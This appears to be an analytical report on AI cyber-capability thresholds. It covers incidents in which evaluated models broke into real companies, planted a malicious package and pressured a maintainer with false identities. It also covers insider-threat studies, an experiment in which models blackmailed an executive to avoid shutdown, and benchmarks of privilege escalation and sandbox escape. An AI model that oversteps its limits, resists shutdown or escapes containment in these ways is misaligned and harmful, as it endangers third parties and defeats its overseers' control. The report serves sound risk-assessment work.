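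Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have had internet access. It found that models had broken into three real organisations across six of those runs.

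In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake by Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The instructions also did not limit where the model could look.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target in four runs, and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and a database holding several hundred rows of live data.
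- **Claude Mythos 5** put a harmful package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and one of them exposed credentials that let the model into a security company's infrastructure.
- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

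The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic wrote that its models had used basic techniques and had not needed any complex flaw. The great majority of the 141,006 runs were not attempts to attack anything on the internet, so the six runs do not give a success rate. The 9,000 targets are more informative, because an attacker who will accept any victim can keep looking until it finds a badly protected one, and needs less skill than an attacker who has to get into one particular company. A capability threshold for outsiders should state which of these attackers it applies to.

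In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems during another of Irregular's tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. In AISI's tests, the released version of Opus 4.6 averaged half the steps on The Last Ones and never completed it. A model can therefore breach a real organisation without being able to complete The Last Ones, if the organisation's defences are weak enough.

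The break-ins took a long time, with each of the seven runs in the four incidents involving between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as a simulation. After more careful study, it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. This revision concerns the models' propensity to attack and doesn't change the evidence about their capability.

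In a similar case, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026, also during an evaluation by Irregular, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*. Public information and guessed credentials were enough, according to The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributed the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing partner.

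The Google and Anthropic cases may not be fully independent. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it had believed nobody owned the name of its fictional target, but the name matched a real domain. Several of its customers' models encountered this problem, and only a small fraction of the runs led to offensive action. The incidents still show that models from different developers could get into real companies, but the shared testing partner makes them weaker evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

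AISI's own incident had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given the models it was testing internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in late July 2026, in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

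In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test systems on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

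AISI gave several causes: the task was hard, mistakes in some instructions made the intended solution look impossible, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and there was no monitoring designed for the test. Some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

The defenders made a large difference. In Anthropic's incidents, the models got into weakly protected systems and two of the victims noticed nothing, whereas a careful maintainer stopped an agent running Mythos 5, one of the same models. The capability an outsider needs therefore depends partly on the victim, and a test range without defenders can measure only part of it.

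### What attackers were doing in autumn 2026

Test results do not show whether criminals are using these abilities. On 3 November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. He gave this warning because AI could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a vast scale, not because it had invented new kinds of attack. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had by then seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. According to the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the agency also expected AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years.

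Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This does not quite conflict with its earlier statement, which compared the exploitation of flaws with the number of flaws that companies were discovering. The later statement was about attackers' use of AI, which could grow even if some attackers were only automating what they had done by hand.

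The attackers used agent software designed for authorised security testing. They ran it on cheap open models, or on closed models bought through illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and that the agents' tools allowed nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. But the attacks were faster, larger in scale and more persistent, and they cost less.

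This suggests that skill has not been the main limit on breaking into easy targets for some time. Cheap agents increase the number of attempts, which raises the expected harm as Anterola and colleagues calculate it, even if each attempt is no more likely to work than a human's. A capability threshold based only on whether a model can do something new would miss that increase.

The NCSC did not say how many of these attacks succeeded. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some caused downtime and others gave the intruders a foothold that agents or people could use for further work. The Last Ones starts from such a foothold, and at least one model that can finish it has been available to download since July 2026.

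## What human insider incidents show about skill and access

For decades, some employees and contractors have misused their access to company computers. Records of these incidents are evidence of how much skill an attacker needs to cause harm when they already have a login. Test ranges built for attackers who start without access can't measure this.

The most detailed public records come from two studies by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Both cover incidents between 1996 and 2002. For each case, researchers worked back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea. They used investigation files, court records, news reports and interviews to answer several hundred questions about the person, the method and the outcome.

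### Theft and fraud in banking

*Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) examined 23 incidents that 26 insiders carried out in banking and finance. Fifteen were fraud, four were theft of intellectual property and four were sabotage.

In 87% of the incidents, insiders used simple, legitimate user commands. Only two incidents involved a script or program, and three involved either impersonating another machine or user on the network or flooding a target with traffic. The researchers found no evidence that any insider had scanned the systems for weaknesses beforehand. Of the 20 insiders whose knowledge they could establish, half did not know what technical security measures their employer had.

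At least three quarters of the 26 insiders had no technical job, though the study is inconsistent about the exact number. It reports that 23% held technical posts, which would be six people, but it also attributes the four sabotage cases to "the only four insiders" in such posts. Six is more likely, because the study also reports that managers considered 33% of the technical insiders difficult, which is possible with six people but not with four.

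Insiders' own access was not always enough. In about a quarter of the incidents, the insider used a colleague's account, sat down at an unattended terminal or talked somebody into helping. One man who worked for a supplier of card payment terminals lacked the login details he needed. He posed as a distraught shop worker, got the details from the card company's help desk, and credited his own card.

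### Sabotage

A year later, *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in which insiders mainly aimed to damage an organisation or harm a particular person. The victims came from several critical sectors, but 63% were in information and telecommunications.

These insiders were very different from those in the banking study. Most (86%) held technical jobs, and the largest group, 38%, were system administrators. When they were hired, 57% received administrator access and another 33% received other privileged access. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases, whereas 81% of the banking insiders wanted money.

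The two samples probably overlap. Four of the sabotage cases (8%) were in banking and finance, the same number as in the banking study. One case, in which a dismissed administrator shut down a system for three days, appears in both reports. The studies should therefore not count as fully independent evidence.

The two groups' different aims help explain the difference. Someone who commits fraud at a bank usually changes records that their job already allows them to change, such as balances or credit histories. The main obstacles are business rules, such as a spending limit or a required second signature. Someone who wants to wreck the system has to act on the servers and programs that hold and process those records, where a clerk normally has no access rights.

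People in technical jobs tend to have skill as well as access rights, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. But 61% of the saboteurs used only relatively unsophisticated methods, such as ordinary commands or taking advantage of poor physical security. Even if that 61% includes every non-technical saboteur, at least 47% of all the saboteurs held technical jobs and used only simple methods. For them, the job seems to have mattered mainly for the access and knowledge of the system it gave them.

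The other 39% used more sophisticated methods, such as scripts, toolkits or scanning. The equivalent share in the banking study was between 13% and 22%, depending on how much its categories overlap. Sabotage therefore took more technical skill on average than the incidents in the banking study, but most of the saboteurs in the sample did not use sophisticated methods.

Theft and sabotage also require different kinds of concealment. An insider committing fraud has to hide it for as long as they want the money to continue. Deleted data is usually missed as soon as somebody needs it, so a saboteur may accept that people will notice the damage and try only to hide who caused it. In the sabotage study, 76% of the insiders took steps to conceal their identity, their actions or both.

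### Losing access and keeping the knowledge

Only 43% of the saboteurs still had authorised access when they attacked. Employers had disabled access for another 31% but had failed to do so for the remaining 26%. More than half were therefore outsiders at the time, although the study calls them all insiders.

Former insiders still knew which systems mattered, which passwords several people shared and which weaknesses nobody had fixed. The insider used another person's login in 33% of cases, though the study's wording doesn't make clear whether this means all its cases or only those where the insider took over or created an account. In 65% of the 26 cases with information on shared accounts, the employer had not changed the passwords after the insider left.

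Failures of this kind still happen. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice charged two brothers who had worked for a federal contractor. It alleged that one of them deleted about 96 databases of government information after the company fired them both that February. Prosecutors also said he asked an AI tool how to clear the system's logs. If so, he could delete the databases without help but needed advice on hiding what he had done.

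An AI agent can lose its access more completely than a person can if its owner revokes every credential it holds. But other copies of the agent, or a successor that inherits its notes, may still have both its knowledge and a working login.

### Five cases

Four of the cases in the table come from the Secret Service and CERT studies, which do not name the organisations. The fifth, at Fannie Mae, a US mortgage finance company, comes from the Justice Department's account.

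| Case | Access | Skill | Loss | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two credit union employees, from 1996 | Permission to alter credit reports as part of their job | Ordinary use of that permission | More than $215,000 | Not reported |
| Currency trader at an investment bank, 1997–2002 | Trading rights, and control of software that recorded and audited trades | Programming, and a detailed knowledge of the bank's checks | More than $600 million | Auditors raised concerns, but their manager told them to stop; the fraud came out after about five years |
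| Administrator at a defence manufacturer | Sole manager of a network he had built | Programming, planning and intimidation of a colleague | More than $10 million, and about 80 jobs | After the software had gone |
| Former employee of a financial services company, 2002 | Access to servers across the US before he resigned | Wrote a destructive program and distributed it to the servers | About $3 million | After the deletion; forensic work identified him |
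| Contractor at Fannie Mae, 2008 | Administrator rights on the company's servers | Wrote a destructive program with a delayed start | None from the planned deletion | Another engineer found the program within days |

The credit union employees are the clearest example of access replacing skill. They caused harm for money by doing the same tasks they normally did at work, and no technical barrier stood in their way.

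The trader, by contrast, was skilled and held an unusual position. He had written much of the software that his employer used to record and check trades, and his supervisor also managed the auditors who were supposed to check him. A trader with the same login but neither advantage would have found it much harder to hide losses for five years.

The two successful deletions show why access to backups matters. The program at the financial services company deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 servers, and repairing the damage cost about $3 million. The program at the defence manufacturer deleted software from a single server, but the damage cost more than three times as much because no other copy of the software existed.

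Before he was dismissed, the manufacturer's administrator moved all the critical software onto one server and bullied a co-worker into handing over the only backup tapes. His administrator rights would have let him delete the live software at any time, but they did not give him the tapes, which he needed to make the loss permanent.

The Fannie Mae case shows that an insider can have enough access and skill and still fail because a colleague happens to discover the plan. A contractor learned on 24 October 2008 that he had lost his job, and hid a program that would have destroyed data across the company's servers the following January. Another engineer came across it on 29 October. If the program had run immediately, nobody would have had those days to find it.

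All five cases involve money and data, whereas many capability thresholds concern deaths. The banking study found no harm to facilities or to specific individuals. A better-known case from Australia shows some of what an insider can do to physical systems. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss, 2008) describes a man who had worked for the contractor that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment in Maroochy Shire, Queensland. After leaving, he took control of the equipment at least 46 times in early 2000 and released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage.

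He no longer had authorised access, but he understood the equipment and had the hardware to communicate with it. Someone without that background would first have had to learn a specialised industrial system. In AISI's tests, the first models to attempt an industrial range made little progress. An agent that already operates a plant might have the necessary knowledge from its ordinary work, so its employer should not assume that the difficulty of such systems protects the plant from that agent.

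### Newer figures on frequency and cost

The newer datasets are much larger but record less about each case. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) puts privilege misuse, the deliberate misuse of legitimate access, at 3% of breaches, down from 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in 2024. The full report, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), gives the share as "just under 4%", but its counts of 766 misuse breaches among 22,624 breaches give 3.4%. Internal actors, including people who made honest mistakes, appeared in 12% of breaches, down from 18% a year earlier.

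The fall doesn't necessarily mean insiders are behaving better. Verizon attributes part of the change to differences in which organisations supply its data and how well they detect insiders. It also collected many more cases from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which outsiders usually run. Adding outsider cases reduces the insiders' share even if insiders do as much harm as before.

The motives are more useful for a comparison with AI. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, money in 33% and a grudge in 4%. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. The employee breaks a rule to get the job done, much as the PocketOS agent went beyond its task when it met an obstacle.

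Verizon's data also support the finding that ordinary staff can cause breaches. Verizon knew the person's role in only 89 misuse breaches, and 54% of those involved an ordinary user. It doesn't report how much skill those users used.

For cost, the largest recent study of insiders comes from the Ponemon Institute, a research company. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, the average organisation in the sample lost $19.5 million a year:

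- Negligent or mistaken insiders cost $10.3 million, at 13.8 incidents a year and about $747,000 per incident.
- Malicious insiders cost $4.7 million.
- Theft of credentials cost $4.5 million.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026) found that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident, down from 86 in 2023. Every organisation in the sample had suffered at least one material insider incident, so the average does not apply to companies in general. The report's sponsor, DTEX, sells software for managing insider risk.

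IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives an average of $4.92 million for a malicious insider attack, the highest of any type of breach for the second year running. Averages can be a poor guide to a typical case, because a few enormous losses pull them up. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed about 70,000 US cyber insurance claims, of which roughly 38,000 led to a recorded loss. Half of the paid claims had an impact below $83,000, but the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million, and an average would have been in the millions.

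The insurance figures are not specific to insiders and leave out uninsured losses, but the older insider cases show a similar spread. Losses in the banking study ranged from $168 to more than $691 million. In the sabotage study, 42% of organisations lost no more than $20,000, and about 11% lost more than $1 million. Someone setting a threshold for catastrophic harm therefore needs to look at the rare, very large cases. The trader's case suggests that at least some of these took much more skill than the typical case.

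### Which insiders the records miss

All these datasets include only incidents that someone discovered and recorded. The Secret Service and CERT researchers found their cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service fraud investigations. They warn that these cases may not represent incidents that never reached those sources, since companies may keep an incident quiet to avoid bad publicity.

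Skilled insiders are probably undercounted because they are better at hiding. Suppose that half of all insider incidents in banking were technically simple and half were sophisticated. If the simple ones were about seven times as likely to come to light, about 87% of the incidents in a study would be simple. This ratio is hypothetical, but the researchers could not rule it out. Their results firmly establish that people with little technical skill have caused serious losses, but not how much of all insider harm such people cause.

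The studies also can't be used to estimate a success rate, because they don't count attempts that ended unnoticed. They include a few incidents with little or no loss, but an employee who tries to change a record, finds that it needs a second approval and gives up may leave nothing for a researcher to find. The studies show that low skill can be enough in a given position, but not how often it would be.

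The studies also define insiders differently. The Secret Service and CERT studies count former employees as insiders, including, for example, a dismissed administrator who logs in with an old password. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* classes former employees as external. Ponemon (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, includes outsiders who steal an employee's credentials, whom Verizon would class as external. Such thefts account for 23% of the cost that Ponemon reports.

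The 3% figure also excludes some destruction of data, the harm discussed so far, because Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if somebody disclosed data to a person who should not have had it. Of the 1,141 misuse incidents in the *2026 DBIR*, 375 had no confirmed disclosure. An insider who deleted a database without copying it would fall in that group.

### From human insiders to AI agents

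The descriptions of how insiders carried out the final act apply most directly to AI. If a bank's process lets a clerk change a credit report, it also lets an AI agent with the clerk's permissions change one, and the agent only has to be able to use the software. The banking cases are the better comparison for an agent with an ordinary employee's access, and the sabotage cases for one with administrator rights.

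Other parts carry over less well. Some of the differences between people and agents increase the risk, and some reduce it.

A human insider is one person, perhaps with an accomplice, whereas a company might run a thousand copies of an AI agent. If each copy had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance per day of seriously misusing its access, the company could expect an incident about every ten days. The copies may also fail together, because an instruction or situation that leads one to misuse its access could lead the others to do the same.

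One standard defence against insiders is a two-person rule, which Keeney and colleagues recommend for important administrative actions so that no insider can release destructive code alone. The rule works because two employees are unlikely to want the same harmful thing at the same time. A second copy of the same model may well make the same mistake as the first, so its approval is worth much less than an independent reviewer's. The rule isn't perfect for people either, since in 74% of the banking incidents, people who took part or stood to benefit knew something about the plan.

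**Speed.** The trader's fraud lasted about five years, and the average incident in Ponemon's study took 67 days to contain. In these incidents, investigators worked at roughly the same pace as the people they were investigating. A deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS would give nobody the chance to step in that the Fannie Mae engineer had. But speed helps less with a fraud that has to continue for months.

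Fear of prison or of losing a career may deter some people from sabotage, but an agent faces neither. Among the saboteurs, 85% had not considered how severe the consequences could be. This doesn't show that fear of punishment matters little, because the sample leaves out employees who thought about prison and decided against sabotage. If agents have nothing comparable holding them back, human incident rates may underestimate the rate for agents. Training may restrain an agent in other ways, but that affects its propensity to cause harm rather than its capability.

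Before their attacks, 80% of the saboteurs had behaved in ways that worried somebody, such as turning up late or arguing with colleagues. In 31% of the cases, other people knew something about the insider's plans or activities. Agents do not give these signals, but their overseers may be able to read their written reasoning and records of earlier tasks, which no employer has for a human. The usefulness of this material depends on whether the reasoning reflects what the agent will do.

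**Judgement.** Long-serving employees know a lot that nobody has written down, such as which customer would complain first or which manager never checks. An agent may lack this knowledge or misread its situation entirely. During Anthropic's tests, models that broke into real companies dismissed good evidence that the companies were real. Poor judgement may make it harder for an agent to commit a deliberate, well-hidden fraud, but it makes accidental damage more likely.

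Companies can record everything an AI agent does, which is rarely practical or acceptable for a person. The human cases suggest that these logs would help more with identifying the culprit than with preventing the harm. System logs helped identify the insider in 74% of the banking incidents, but auditing or monitoring first caught the insider in only 22%, while customers noticed 35%. Even a complete log can prevent harm only if a person or another system reads it in time.

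Logs may also fail to show who acted. According to a sponsored post published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, agents often run with the permissions of the employee who uses them. If an agent has no identity of its own, a log may show the employee's account without making clear whether the employee or the agent acted. The post offers no data, but the same problem occurred in the banking study, where some employees shared passwords and nobody could be sure who had used an account.

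Security specialists already take the comparison with insiders seriously. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Their agenda includes the risk that agents will act against the systems in which they operate, and the experts ranked better permission frameworks for agents as the third most important priority. The ranking reflects opinions, and some of the authors work for companies that would profit from the recommendations.

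### AI models in an employee's role

The best-known experiment on AI models as insiders is *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions (2025). They gave 16 leading models from several developers the role of an email agent at a fictional company. Each model could read the company's messages and send its own without approval. The models had harmless business goals, but in some versions of the test the company planned to replace the model or had adopted new goals that conflicted with the model's.

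In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut it down that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. In another scenario, some models passed confidential documents to a competitor. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

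The experiment was mainly about propensity, but it is also relevant to capability. The models read an inbox, noticed a useful fact and wrote a message, all with permissions a company might give an ordinary email assistant. They did not break into anything or expand their access. A general language model of early 2025 was capable enough to attempt blackmail with that access, just as a bank clerk was capable enough to alter a credit report.

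The blackmail rates are a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail someone at a real company. The researchers arranged the situation so that the model had few other ways to protect its goal, and they put the damaging information where the model would find it. They reported knowing of no such case in real use.

It is unclear how far the models believed the scenario. When Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, it used blackmail in about 55% of runs, compared with under 7% when it stated that it was in a test. Tests might therefore underestimate bad behaviour. But the researchers did not control which runs the model took to be real, so something else about those runs could explain part of the difference.

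In a later AISI test, conducted outside a simulation, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. The case shows that models can turn to manipulating people when they have real access to them. The agent was acting as an outsider, though, so it is not evidence that an agent would blackmail its employer.

In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Francesca Gomez tested whether measures against human insiders would also work on models. Programmes for human staff often give employees a way to raise grievances before they lead to sabotage, and Keeney and colleagues recommend formal procedures for this. Gomez gave models in the blackmail scenario a similar channel, where raising a concern guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Across ten models and 66,600 runs, the average rate of blackmail fell from about 39% to about 1%.

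That is a large effect for a simple measure, although it comes from variations on one artificial scenario. The channel changed the models' behavior but not their capabilities.

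## How far an agent can raise its own access

An agent can sometimes raise its own access while it works. If an agent with a clerk's account can make itself an administrator, its owner should assess its risk by what an administrator could do. Restricting an agent's access is therefore only as effective as the controls that stop it from gaining more.

Researchers measure an agent's ability to raise its own access by giving it limited rights on a prepared system, telling it to get more, and recording whether it succeeds. Outsiders also have to raise their access after they break in, but for an agent that already works inside a company, doing so may be the only difficult step left.

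### From an ordinary account to administrator

In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) of TU Wien ran some of the earliest tests. They built 12 Linux machines and deliberately put one weakness in each. The model started with an ordinary user's account and had up to 60 steps to become the administrator, who controls the whole machine.

OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, the best model tested, succeeded on 33% of the machines in the basic set-up. It reached 66% when it kept a running summary of what it had learned, and 83% when the researchers also gave it a hint about each machine. A professional tester with seven years' experience took control of nine of the 12 machines (75%) in about five minutes each, and 11 with the same hints. One of the nine successes without hints is doubtful because the tester recognised a password from an earlier machine. Two existing automated tools succeeded on one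 and two machines respectively.

By spring 2026 the test was too easy for the strongest models. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each machine without hints, and it became administrator in all 120 runs. Each success cost about 18 cents. The human tester worked under different limits, so the comparison with people is rough. The runs cover only 12 weaknesses, so they are good evidence of reliability on those 12 and weaker evidence about others.

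The researchers' result for a much smaller model matters more for thresholds. They took an open model with four billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and trained it on practice machines that shared none of the test machines' details. The training cost about $121 and raised the model's success rate from 41% to 93%. Each success afterwards cost about a fifth of a cent. All eight of the trained model's failures were on one machine, which had a type of weakness the researchers had left out of the training.

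The small model had learned to exploit familiar mistakes, and it would probably make little progress on a long attack like AISI's The Last Ones. A company that tests only for whole-network attacks could therefore rate such a model harmless and give it an ordinary account on a carelessly configured server. The model could then take control of that server within minutes.

### From one machine to a company network

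Administrator rights on one machine may not be enough to reach a company's data. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) tested the next stage on a simulated office network of five Windows servers in three domains (groups of computers and accounts under common control). The agent began on a machine connected to the network, with a list of likely usernames but no working login for any company account.

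The researchers used two OpenAI models, o1 to plan and GPT-4o to carry out the plan. In six two-hour runs, the agent took over one to three accounts per run, even though more than a third of its commands were invalid. The paper reports an average cost of $17.47 per account, which gives each run equal weight, but dividing the total cost by the 11 accounts gives about $12.60. No human attempted the same task, but the researchers noted that testing companies charge $100 to $300 an hour.

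A year later, Happe and Cito (2026) reported in *Cochise* on five runs each with Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the same kind of network. Each model took over at least one whole domain in every run, and all three domains in three of its five runs. Each compromised account now cost an average of 74 cents with Opus 4.7 and 11 cents with Gemini 3 Flash. Three full takeovers in five runs are compatible with a true rate between about 23% and 88%. The researchers had also changed the program around the models, which may explain part of the improvement.

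They compared the network to that of a badly maintained small firm and called for tests on networks with active defenders and fewer weaknesses. AISI now has a range with fewer weaknesses, Zero Energy, but it has no defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run.

### Out of a container

Developers often run an agent in a container, a closed-off part of a computer where it can install software and run programs without affecting the rest of the computer. The agent may already have full administrator rights inside the container, in which case the next level of access is the host, the computer running the container.

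In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) at AISI and the University of Oxford tested this barrier. They built 18 containers, each with a known weakness, and hid a piece of text on the host. They counted an escape if the model could read that text. They told the model that it was in a container and had to get out, but not which weakness the container had. They ran each container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so that a model that escaped the container would still be confined to the virtual machine.

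The first models did well on the two easiest of five difficulty levels, which an expert estimated would take a security professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs at the middle level but solved nothing at the two hardest. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

Within months, Claude Mythos Preview escaped from each of the 18 containers at least once in five tries. It failed in 14 runs, a success rate of about 84% if it made all 90 planned runs. It had a budget of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times what the earlier models had, so the improvement is not all due to the model.

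In all 14 of those failures, the agent crashed its own environment. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because, in real use, they would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable if the company running the agent investigates crashes, but a company that restarts the container automatically would give the agent another try.

Hints helped some models much more than others. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, but the same kind of hint hardly helped GPT-5 when it had enough time. An agent inside a company may already have such hints if it can read maintenance records or a list of overdue updates. In that case, its score with hints is the better guide to its ability.

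A model can also score low because it is unwilling to keep trying. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, against 50% for the older GPT-5. It stopped trying before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and about 46% of all its runs contained wording that resembled a refusal. Its score may therefore understate what it could do if it kept trying, though Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have damaged its skills as an agent.

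The UK's NCSC considers containers too weak to be the main barrier. According to Marchand and colleagues, it recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

### When nobody planted a weakness

All these tests start with a system that researchers know to be breakable. The chance that an agent raises its access on a real system is the product

$$P_{\text{escalation}} = P_{\text{weakness}} \times P_{\text{success given weakness}}$$

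where the first factor is the chance that the system has a weakness the agent could use. The Linux and container tests set that factor to one. They show that strong models nearly always succeed when a familiar weakness is present, but not how often real systems have one.

How far an agent can raise its own access also depends on how many systems it can reach. Suppose one server in five has a usable weakness. An agent confined to one server would have a 20% chance of finding a weakness, while an agent that could try ten would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the weaknesses occur independently. If a company copies the same set-up to every server, all of them or none of them may have the weakness.

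A careful company can lower the first factor by installing updates promptly, but strong models may also find weaknesses that nobody has reported. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher at the security company told OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary virtual machine with no planted weaknesses. The first attempt crashed the host, which the article counts as an escape. After the researcher installed every available update for that version of Linux, the agent escaped through known weaknesses that the updates did not cover.

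The researcher then rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the latest source code and removed unneeded features. The agent escaped again after roughly 12 hours, this time using three previously unknown weaknesses and one that developers had already fixed, though the fix had not yet reached the host's version of Linux. The result comes from one researcher and one computer, and the researcher restarted the host after crashes that a real security team might have investigated.

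The agent did not escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine designed to expose as little software as possible to attack, but it crashed the host there too. The researcher thought the agent might have escaped with more time.

Well-defended software was also harder for the models of spring 2026. *ExploitBench* (2026) gave models a known weakness in a browser component, together with its fix, and measured their progress towards full control across 16 stages. The eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and crashed it but did not reliably get much further. An unreleased model reached the later stages that the public models usually missed. Whether an agent can use a known weakness to gain control therefore depends on the model.

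### Where models stand

The table gives the newest results for each barrier.

| Barrier | Result | Weakness | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account to administrator on one Linux machine (Normann and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7: 120 of 120 runs | One planted in each machine; no hints | One professional: 9 of 12 machines, or 11 with hints |
| Foothold to control of an office network (Happe and Cito, 2026) | Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash: all three domains in 3 of 5 runs each | Many, in a network built for training | None |
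| Container to host (Marchand and colleagues) | Claude Mythos Preview: each of 18 tasks at least once in five tries | One planted in each task; no hints | An expert's estimates of the time needed |
| Ordinary virtual machine to host (Trail of Bits) | GPT 5.6-Cyber: two completed escapes | None planted | None |
| Firecracker to host (Trail of Bits) | GPT 5.6-Cyber: no escape, but the host crashed | None planted | None |

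These models all predate GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so their successes are probably a minimum for what the strongest models of December 2026 can do. The failure against Firecracker needs retesting with newer models for the same reason.

None of the tests had a security team that could shut the agent out. A company that notices the first failed attempt and revokes the agent's login may be safe even if the agent would eventually have broken through. But strong isolation can make detection harder. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that corporate customers' security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine that contained Anthropic's Cowork agent. Anthropic now lets those customers retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

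Agents have also raised their access without being told to. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox, a closed-off working environment, to finish a task, and OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment in the Hugging Face incident. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on AI systems that attack their own hosts as the fifth most cost-effective priority in AI security.

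### When a restricted position counts as restricted

For a threshold, the practical question is whether to assess an agent by the access it was given or by the next level up. These results support treating a position as restricted only if it meets four conditions:

1. The barrier would still hold if the agent became administrator of everything on its own side.
2. Testers have let the same model, or a stronger one, attack the barrier as the company actually runs it, and the model has not got through.
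3. The company keeps the barrier up to date and repeats the test when the model or the system changes.
4. Nothing the agent can already reach gives it the next level of access.

If a barrier fails any of these conditions, the assessor should assume that the agent has the next level of access and apply the same conditions to the barrier above that level. The process stops at the first barrier that meets every condition.

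Anthropic applied something like the first condition in an early design of Cowork. Of the six main mechanisms that isolated the agent, two ran outside its virtual machine's operating system and would have kept working even if the agent had gained administrator rights inside. The other four might have failed, and Anthropic deliberately relied on them less.

The second condition requires many attempts. If a model fails 60 times out of 60, its true success rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, an agent with 20 independent tries would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. The testers should also give the model at least as much time, computing budget and inside knowledge as it will have when deployed. If a company reliably detects failed attempts and stops the agent after the first one, it should use the single-attempt rate, but it has to test its detection too.

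An agent's existing rights can defeat the fourth condition even when no barrier breaks, as the token at PocketOS did. A permitted connection can have a similar effect. In a case that a third party reported to Anthropic, files left Cowork's virtual machine through a connection to Anthropic's own service, which the agent needed to work. Nothing broke out of the virtual machine, but Anthropic's filter for outgoing traffic checked only the destination.

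An agent can also get more access by asking people for it. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approved about 93% of the agent's permission requests. If a busy employee can grant higher rights with one click, the assessor should usually treat the agent as already having them. An independent reviewer who regularly refuses unsafe requests is a better barrier, provided the company has measured how often that reviewer catches such requests.

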